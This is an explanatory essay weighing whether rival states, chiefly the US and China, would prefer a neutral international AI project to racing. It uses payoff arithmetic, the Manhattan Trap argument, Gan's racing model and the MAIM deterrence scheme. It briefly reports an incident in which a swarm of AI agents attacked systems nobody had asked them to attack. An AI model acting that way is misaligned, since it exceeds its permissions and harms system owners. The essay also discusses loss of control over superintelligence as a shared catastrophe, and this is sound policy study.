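# Why rival states might prefer a neutral international AI project to each other's lead

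## The rivals, the proposal and the basic ideas

A neutral international AI project is a proposed organisation that would develop the most capable AI under rules preventing any one rival state from controlling the organisation or keeping the results to itself. In nearly everything written on the subject, the rivals are the United States and China, which both build advanced AI and have nuclear weapons. Writers on AI have proposed versions of the idea for more than a decade, borrowing from 1940s plans for atomic energy.

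Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, within a decade or so. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, might follow soon after, because AI systems would by then be doing the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry behind the proposal, which is that whoever reaches superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Superintelligent AI might, for example, locate an enemy's missile submarines or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites for the opposing view, thinks countermeasures could thwart such schemes, but a government can act on the fear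 without being sure it is justified.

A leader in Washington or Beijing might support an AI project that neither country controls because racing could end in the rival's victory, which the leader would find intolerable. The leader would rather win outright but can't be sure of winning, so the neutral project may be the best outcome available.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think the gamble is a bad one. Second place could mean annihilation if war came. Leading is dangerous too, since a state that falls behind has a reason to launch a preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. Mutual disarmament, the usual remedy for an arms race, looks unattractive to them here. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, whereas a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and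 the wealth that the same systems would have produced. What they want instead is for both states to get the technology at the same moment. Software makes that easier than it sounds, because a trained model is a file and copying a file costs almost nothing. (Running it is another matter. A state with a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run a ten-thousandth as many copies.)

The case for a neutral project rests mainly on two premises, that each rival is unsure of winning and that losing would be terrible. A government that rejects either premise has a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because it could use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety. In his account, the leader slows down at the dangerous moment, gets the engineering right, and then negotiates international rules from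 a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this seems to assume China would do nothing in the meantime. They add that the winner might lose control of its own AI, a danger the simple argument omits. If that chance is large, outright victory is worth less than it looks, and the neutral project becomes more attractive by comparison.

### What counts as neutral

People use "international AI project" to mean at least three different bodies, and a rival would have good reason to distrust one of them.

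The joint lab is a neutral project that the rivals own and run. Goldstein and Salib propose one, formed by merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one. Beijing and Washington could both regard such a lab as neutral, as long as neither could lock the other out. Each would have its own people in the lab and receive the results as they came.

A project run by one side and its allies differs from a neutral one, even if its members come from a dozen countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends an allied project modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would lead and make the day-to-day decisions. Partner countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and countries outside the project would receive a broad share of the benefits. Forethought argues that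 this plan is feasible because Washington might agree to it, and that it would still be safer than a purely American project.

That may well be right, but it doesn't make the project neutral. Beijing would see it as an American lead with a promise attached. One of Forethought's notes warns that the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government, and urges credible reassurances to non-members about their sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also favours a US-led partnership of allies, suggests that an adversary would find it harder to portray a joint project as illegitimate. Perhaps it would, but a rival that fears domination will care more about who controls the project than about how it looks.

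The remaining possibility is a body run by third countries, or by all countries together. Either could be neutral, though it can be unclear which countries count as third countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses a case in which American allies, shut out of Washington's own project, pool their resources without it, perhaps around a European research programme for which the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion. Washington would not control that project, but the East Asian members would still depend on American forces for their defence against China, so Chinese officials would probably doubt its neutrality.

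Hardware adds to the problem. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making AI chips, and that suppliers can withhold chips far more easily than data or algorithms. A third-country project therefore needs the consent of whichever governments can cut off its compute, meaning the chips and running time needed to train and use AI. So a suspicious government would learn little from the membership list alone. It would also ask where the machines are and who could take the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model.

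### A short history of the idea

In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report and then the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations, proposed international control of atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues treat both as forerunners of the idea of concentrating advanced AI research in an international monopoly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that developers who worked together would be less rushed, could spend more on safety and would spread the benefits more widely. A 2023 proposal described a specific institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). In 2024 the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and Sastry and colleagues listed a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways governments might direct computing power. In 2025 the emphasis moved towards self-interest,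 with two proposals that don't depend on goodwill between the two governments. Goldstein and Salib published their case for the joint lab, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.

### The starting position in late 2026

The United States is the leader, and China is the trailing state. By how much is harder to say.

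The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. It found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

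After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed the US frontier began to depend heavily on the measure used. The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated that K3 was four and a half to five and a half months behind on Epoch's index, but less than two months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index falls on agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, while Epoch's method adjusts for how hard each test is. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier systems.

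China looks closer to the United States when the gap is measured in percentages rather than months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months because many tests have a maximum score, so strong models bunch near the top and the last few points can take a long time to gain.

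All of these numbers measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government wondering whether it can win would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, scaling01's central estimates were that two Chinese developers would catch up nearly nine months after launch, while a trend line for Chinese models as a whole gave eleven months. These are one writer's extrapolations, and the labs may have stronger models that they have not released.

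Broad measures seem to put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at the upper end of that range, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) hamper Chinese labs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that part of China's capability comes from American work, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might too, so the lag in months is a poor guide to what China could do alone.

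The American and Chinese AI industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes an American frontier contested largely by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. This complicates any plan to merge the two countries' efforts, because a merger with one leading Chinese company would leave out many others.

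Whether China is racing at all is in dispute. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has itself repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. The argument for a neutral project depends on each government fearing the other's lead. If only one does, the argument is less persuasive to the other, although Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could bring one about.

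No neutral project exists. A 2026 survey of the options describes international AI projects only as proposals, and the scheme modelled on Intelsat is also a proposal.

### The vocabulary

Much of the argument about such a project uses terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to someone, counting everything they care about. A commuter's payoff from driving depends on the travel time, which may be thirty minutes if the neighbours take the bus and seventy if they drive too, and on the commuter's mood on arrival. A state's payoff from winning an AI race depends on the wealth and security it gains, and also on the chance that the winning system escapes control.

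An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing alone. For example, French motorists drive on the right, and no single motorist would gain by switching to the left. People can be stuck in an equilibrium that they all dislike.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example of two rivals ending up with a result that is worse for both. Suppose two bakers on the same street would each like Sundays off, but would like the other's customers even more. If one closes, the other gains customers by opening, and if one opens, the other must open too or lose regulars. So both open, split the trade much as before, and get no rest.

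Now suppose the bakers are older and value rest more than new customers, but would still give up rest to keep the customers they have. This is a *trust dilemma*, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other is also restrained. The table ranks the outcomes for one baker, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome for one baker | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
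| Both close | 3 | 4 |
| Opens while the other closes | 4 | 3 |
| Both open | 2 | 2 |
| Closes while the other opens | 1 | 1 |

The trust dilemma differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of the top two ranks, but it has two equilibria, one where both bakers close and one where both open. The prisoner's dilemma has only the second, which is worse for both. Which equilibrium the bakers reach in the trust dilemma depends on what each expects the other to do. If we treat the ranks as amounts and *p* is the chance that the other baker closes, closing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and opening is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so closing is better when *p* is above one half. If losing the regulars would be ruinous, say −5 instead of 1, closing is better only when *p* is above seven eighths.

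The worse it would be to fall behind in AI, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too. The fear of falling behind therefore makes a neutral project attractive but also hard to trust. Two governments face a prisoner's dilemma if each would prefer dominance to a safe share, and a trust dilemma if each would prefer the safe share.

*Deterrence* means discouraging an action by making someone expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. Suppose a train ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and inspectors catch one fare-dodger in ten. Dodging costs €6 on average, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If inspectors caught only one in thirty, the average cost would fall to €2 and some passengers would take the chance. The MAIM proposal applies the same reasoning to a state considering a dash for dominance. The proposal is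 strongest under mutual checking, where each rival can watch, and if necessary stop, the other's attempt to gain a decisive advantage.

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have both reason and power to break it. For example, a homeowner who wants a new roof may refuse to pay the builder in full in advance, because a builder who already has the money has less reason to come back. Homeowners get round this by paying in stages or relying on the courts, but no court can compel a great power to keep its word. Goldstein and Salib describe an AI version of the problem, in which two states promise to share their best models, but one secretly builds a better model and hands over the inferior one. They think a joint lab would remove the temptation as long as it stayed the best lab in the world, which each side would need some way of knowing.

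## When a state gains more by joining than by racing

A state deciding whether to join a neutral project has to compare it with continuing to race, which the state might win. Nearly every government would accept that the project is better than a rival's victory, but that does little to settle whether joining is better than racing.

The argument therefore needs a stronger claim, that the project is better than the gamble of racing. Let *W* be the value to a state of winning, *L* the value of losing, *N* the value of the neutral project and *p* the state's chance of winning. The state gains by joining if

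*N* > *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*

If a state has no chance of winning, *p* is zero and joining requires only the weak claim, *N* > *L*. A leader has a fair chance of winning, so the project must offer it more. *N* must be the value of the project as it would actually run, including the chance that the other side cheats.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, both states value winning at 100, the neutral project at 60 and losing at 0. If the leader's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth 100*p* to it, so it joins if *p* is below 60%. The trailing state wins whenever the leader doesn't, so it joins if *p* is above 40%. The leader presumably has at least an even chance, so in this example the trailing state always wants to join and the outcome depends on the leader's choice. The leader gains 5 by joining if its chance of winning is 55%, but loses 10 if its chance is 70%.

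The two governments may disagree about the odds. If Washington gives itself a 65% chance and Beijing gives itself 62%, both stay out of the project, even if their true chances are equal and both would do better by joining. Rendall and colleagues think such disagreement is likely, because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise.

The calculation can also include a catastrophe that would ruin both states, such as losing control of a superintelligence. If it is worth −100 to each state, and its probability is 15% in a race and 3% in the project, then racing is worth 0.85 × 100*p* − 15 to the leader, where *p* is its chance of winning. The project is worth 0.97 × 60 − 3, or 55.2, so the leader now joins if *p* is below about 83%. The table shows how this threshold changes under other assumptions.

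| Version of the example | The leader joins if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| Basic version (100, 60 and 0) | 60% |
| Losing is worth −100 instead of 0 | 80% |
| Shared catastrophe worth −100, at 15% in a race and 3% in the project | 83% |
| The same catastrophe, at 15% in both | 60% |
| Catastrophe at 15% and 3%, but no worse than losing (0) | 68% |

The fourth row matters most for the debate about AI risk. If the project is as dangerous as the race, the risks cancel out and the limit returns to 60%, however dangerous the technology is. Supporters of a neutral project therefore have to show that it would be safer than the race, not just that advanced AI is dangerous. If the project's risk were 3%, a race risk above about 22% would make joining worthwhile even for a leader that was certain to win.

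Fear of losing makes racing less attractive, but it also makes joining less attractive if the rival might cheat. When losing is worth −100, the limit rises to 80%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the rival uses the project as cover and wins anyway, the project's value falls from 60 to 44, and the limit falls to 72%.

### Where the extra value comes from

The basic example implicitly assumes that joining creates more total value than racing. The two states' shares of 60 add up to 120, while the race yields only 100, all of it for the winner. This leaves the source of the extra 20 unexplained.

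Suppose there is no extra value, because the states care only about power over each other and whatever one gains the other loses. The project then has 100 to divide. The leader wants more than 100*p* and the trailing state wants more than 100(1 − *p*), and those two demands add up to more than 100. No division satisfies both. In a purely zero-sum contest, then, two states that agree about the odds can't both strictly prefer the project. (They could if each was too gloomy about its own chances, but that's a poor foundation for an institution.)

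A leader that is more likely than not to win the race may still gain more by joining, because joining avoids the losses from racing. If racing makes each state lose 10 whether or not it wins, and the project splits the 100 equally, the leader compares 50 from joining with an expected 100*p* − 10 from racing. Joining is better when *p*, its chance of winning, is below 60%, the same limit as before.

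Dislike of risk can also make a state prefer joining to racing. Suppose the value of the prize to a government rises with the square root of the share it gets, so that the first slice is worth more than the last. If the whole prize is worth 100, a guaranteed half is worth about 71, while a coin toss for all of it is worth 50. Even a guaranteed share of 36% would be worth 60. But some governments may see anything short of dominance as nearly worthless, and they would prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed half.

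The remaining source of surplus is shared danger, and most of the arguments below depend on it. Shared danger creates a surplus even if neither government is cautious by temperament or minds the expense. Medicines and wealth that both states could enjoy would also add to the surplus, although a state that thinks only about relative power will discount them. Dividing the surplus is a separate bargaining problem.

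### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions made by people who urge the United States to build superintelligence first, and try to show from them that racing is dangerous. The assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

If both are true, China would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence, and it might attack data centres or chip plants first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid that risk. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard given the buildings, electricity and supply chains involved. Or China might think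 it could win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Tighter security doesn't help much either, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep pace by spying.

If the United States gets through all that, it will have a system that can defeat any army, including its own, so losing control of it would be about as bad as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a lead would be decisive, loss of control is also more likely. A lead becomes decisive only if capabilities jump very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or step in. A quick jump leaves engineers little time to work out how to control the result. Even a controlled system would give a few people at home, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, the means to carry out a coup.

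Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs to a state are 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think checking could work even if it were far from perfect.

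That figure is hard to believe. It depends on rating domination by a rival (0) as only slightly worse than a race (1). If domination is rated −50 instead, a state needs to be 86% sure. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

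Their paper also contains an example that leads to the opposite choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States regards those outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. This is consistent with the trust dilemma, which predicts that a state will race against a rival it doesn't trust. But the United States would have to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint before holding back, whereas the figure in the payoff table was 11%. The argument explains well why both states might prefer restraint, but it leaves open how much trust they need, which a treaty negotiator would want to know.

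The danger of a coup also seems a weaker reason for governments to join than the other two, though it should worry citizens a great deal. Officials who expect to control the system may welcome the extra power, and the Chinese leadership has no liberal democracy to protect.

Katzke and Futerman defend mutual restraint, so their argument supports a neutral project only indirectly. The first two dangers would shrink under such a project, because a rival inside it has less reason to attack it and a project without competitors can take its time. The third would remain, because the project would hold the same overwhelming system and somebody could seize it. For the joining condition, "The Manhattan Trap" supports a lower estimate of the value of racing but offers little evidence about the value of *N*.

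### How much rivalry adds to the speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to measure what makes competitors hurry. The model covers three competing AI labs, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A faster lab finishes sooner, but it passes each dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize. The earlier a lab finishes relative to the others, the more likely it is to win.

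Gan then calculates each lab's "hurdle", meaning how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk before the lab will accept it. Risk here means cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). With *n* labs, the hurdle is

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets *n* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. For a sense of scale, a cut of that size would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. A racing lab would refuse a month's delay that achieved any less.

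| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Three labs, % a month | One lab, % a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard | (*n* − 1)*r* | 0.50 | 0 |
| Contest for the prize | *κ*(*n* − 1)*π* | 7.5 | 0 |

Discounting is ordinary impatience, in that a payoff next month is worth a little less than one today. The shared-hazard part arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The contest part is by far the largest. A head start takes winning chances away from the other labs, but the industry as a whole gains nothing because somebody gets the prize at any speed.

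A rule binding all three labs to the same pace would lower the hurdle to 0.25%. In Gan's baseline, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance.

As Gan acknowledges, the 7.5% is a residual. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, calculated that a month's delay at that speed is worth 8.3%, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two parts didn't explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle is only 1.7%, and the contest accounts for about one percentage point of it. If the chance is below roughly 12%, the model can't match the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. The model is therefore good evidence that rivalry speeds labs up, but much weaker evidence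 for any particular figure.

Gan doesn't model a merger, but with a single lab, the formula loses its contest and shared-hazard parts, leaving only discounting. The nearest case in the paper is an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace of the common rule. A joint lab that gave its results to both governments simultaneously should have much the same effect. Gan points out that private research outside the shared pool would bring back part of the contest, and a member state's secret lab would count as such research.

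Combining American companies into one national project and Chinese companies into another would achieve much less, because most of the pressure to hurry would remain. With two labs left, Gan's hurdle is 5.0% a month and the chance of catastrophe is 53%.

The direction of this result probably carries over to states, but the percentages don't. In Gan's model the losing labs do fairly well, since each keeps a quarter of what the winner has, whereas a state that lost to a rival with a decisive advantage might keep nothing. With two contestants and nothing for the loser, the formula gives a hurdle of 8.0%, so two states would race about as hard as three companies. That assumes a month's head start matters as much between states as between companies, which nobody has measured. A government should also be more careful than the labs in the model, because it answers for its whole population while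 they count only their own stakes. But governments can threaten and sabotage each other, which pushes the other way. Gan leaves agreements between countries to separate work.

### The leader's case for refusing

A leader could accept everything so far and still refuse to join, because it likes its odds or dislikes the project.

As a rough illustration, in a two-way contest using Gan's model and value of *κ*, the American lead of roughly four to nine months gives the leader a 57% to 66% chance of winning. That range includes the 60% limit in the basic example. If a head start counts for twice as much, the range is 65% to 79%. Both ranges are below the 83% limit in the version with a shared catastrophe, so a leader would join if it took the danger seriously and probably wouldn't otherwise.

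The case for refusing to join usually starts from how much the winner of the race stands to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies should get there first, a strategy called the "entente". LessWrong (Curated & Popular)'s *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), a podcast reading of a critical essay, quotes the plan. To gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei also wrote of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal.

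This depends on a judgement about *N*. Someone who thinks an authoritarian government would use its half of the technology to entrench its rule, at home and perhaps abroad, might value the project at 30 instead of 60. Even with the shared catastrophe included, the limit would then fall to about 48%, and no leader with an even chance would join. I think this is the most serious objection to the running example, and we can't answer it with arithmetic.

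If a leader could use its lead to reduce its own risk to the project's 3%, in the way Aschenbrenner suggests, the limit would go back to 60%. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider and reject another argument for racing. The argument is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. They reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. They add that a test for dangerous behaviour is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails.

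Amodei has since moved some way towards that view. In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for a slowdown, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

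A slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead of four to nine months unless Chinese labs slowed down as well, either by agreement or because they depend on copying American models. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and would keep the export controls on chips. The essay also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. A player in a trust dilemma would choose the same way, but this doesn't amount to wanting to share a laboratory.

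In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente is against American security interests, regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. He calls it a suicide race. In terms of the joining condition, his view implies that no state can obtain *W*, because whoever finishes first loses control to the machines. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about whether loss of control is more likely than lasting authoritarian rule, and people who dread both can differ widely on that.

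Tegmark's objection also applies to a neutral project. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an international laboratory doesn't either, and its 3% risk is wishful thinking. Tegmark recommends building only "tool AI", systems that people can control. His objection favors a neutral project only if the project would use its freedom from competition to wait until control was possible.

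### Would winning be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, as both sides have assumed so far. They picture AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They give several reasons why a rival would stay close. Pushing the frontier forward may get harder with each step, while followers can learn from the leader's models. In 2025 AI companies couldn't stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Military strength also depends on making weapons in large numbers, which takes factories and time. And a rival that saw itself falling too far behind might resort to sabotage.

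A feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI could open a much wider gap between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this but argue that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would have the advantage. Amodei reports that AI progress has sped up since the summer of 2026 because AI is helping to build its successors, which makes the wider gap more plausible than it was when they wrote.

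Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how the dangers of a race and doubts about decisive advantage change a state's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

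But a state never does worse by racing in this table. If its rival holds back, racing and restraint both give 3, and if its rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. The slightest doubt that the rival will hold back is therefore enough to make racing the better choice. The table leaves out Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other argument, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They could also have raised the 0, because if racing alone doesn't bring dominance, the state that held back isn't dominated. If that payoff were above 1, restraint would never do worse than racing.

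James Fearon is more sceptical. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and so aren't an independent voice, discuss his chapter in a 2025 RAND Corporation collection. Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces, and he also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. That's fair, but it only keeps open the possibility of a disarming strike and gives no reason to think one is likely. Fearon's point about countermeasures at least concerns things that engineers understand.

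If Fearon is right, the case for racing is much weaker, but so is the fear that was supposed to bring states into a neutral project. Suppose winning is worth only 70, because the loser keeps its nuclear deterrent, and losing is worth 50 for the same reason. If the project is still worth 60, a state gains by joining only when its chance of winning is below 50%, so the leader doesn't join. Once the shared catastrophe is included again, at 15% in a race and 3% in the project, racing is worth only 44.5 even to a leader certain of victory, while the project is worth 55.2. The leader then joins whatever its odds. The argument for joining therefore depends more on the project being safer than the race when victory is less decisive.

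## How the power to stop a rival changes the choice

In the comparison so far, a state that races either wins or loses. If its rival can interfere, the race may also end in a stalemate, in which neither state gains a decisive advantage and each watches the other closely.

Rivals that can stop each other's projects reach a stalemate in several steps. Suppose the United States starts a project that could give it a decisive advantage. Chinese intelligence has to notice the project early enough to act. Chinese leaders have to decide that they can't accept the result, and threaten to disable the project. American officials then have to believe that China would carry out the threat and that the attempt would work. If they do, the project is worth less to them, and they may give it up. The same steps apply to a Chinese project, with the roles reversed.

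To stop an American bid, China has to notice it in time, be willing to act and succeed. If the chance of each is 80%, China stops only about half of American bids.

### What stalemate does to the example

In the basic example, winning is worth 100, the neutral project 60 and losing 0. A leader with a 90% chance of winning values the race at 90, so it races. Suppose the trailing state can stop half of the leader's otherwise successful bids, and that the stalemate is worth 20 to the leader. The leader wins 45% of the time, reaches a stalemate 45% of the time and loses 10% of the time. Racing is then worth 54, so the leader joins the project. If a stalemate is worth 50 instead, racing is worth 67.5 and the leader still races.

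These figures let only the trailing state do the stopping. If the leader can also stop half of the trailing state's winning bids, racing is worth slightly more, 55 or 70, and the choices stay the same. In general, if rivals stop a share *s* of all winning bids and stalemate is worth *T*, racing is worth

(1 − *s*)(*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*) + *sT*

The table shows how bad stalemate has to be before a leader joins.

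| Share of winning bids that rivals stop | A leader with a 90% chance joins if stalemate is worth less than | A leader with a 65% chance joins if stalemate is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −30 | 45 |
| 50% | 30 | 55 |
| 75% | 50 | 58 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

If each state can always stop the other from winning, the odds of winning no longer matter, and each state compares the project with stalemate. Neither has a reason to join if stalemate is just as good, so the power to stop a rival favours a neutral project only when stalemate is clearly worse.

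An imperfect ability to stop a rival helps the project most when the race is close. It can even help when both governments are overconfident. When Washington put its chance of winning at 65% and Beijing put its own at 62%, both stayed out of the project. If each could stop half of the other's bids, racing would be worth 57.5 to Washington and 56 to Beijing, even with a stalemate valued at 50, and both would join.

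### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the United States and China are already in this position. They expect a government to see a rival's dash for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because a rival that kept control of its system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. The government would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and the rival, foreseeing this, would have little reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

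The argument relies on large AI projects being easy to interrupt. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments preserve this weakness through understandings against fortifying data centres, much as the superpowers limited their own missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each stayed exposed to the other.

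Each side also has to know what the other is doing. Governments would rely on spying at first, and the threat of sabotage would then give them leverage to demand inspections. Inspections should help them avoid sabotaging data centres that only run consumer services.

The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research. If the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

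The last condition is that rivals can control escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. If both governments know the ladder in advance, they are less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities and AI chips kept away from extremists, who might not respond to threats.

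### Drawing a line and watching it

Most critics accept that a state might want to stop a rival, but they doubt that it could do so reliably enough to change the rival's mind.

In *Refining MAIM*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis compares the scheme with seven conditions for successful deterrence. (Abecassis writes in a personal capacity.) Every route to the outcome a state wants to prevent must cross the red line, and it must be possible to monitor the line and explain it to the other side. The state must have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened damage must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to losses and gains.

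Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part. Once AI systems can do all the research, very little time may remain before somebody turns them into a decisive weapon. AI's contribution to research also grows gradually, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Setting the line earlier doesn't help much, because progress is general. A company that trains a better programming model also gets a better AI researcher, and it often can't predict how much better.

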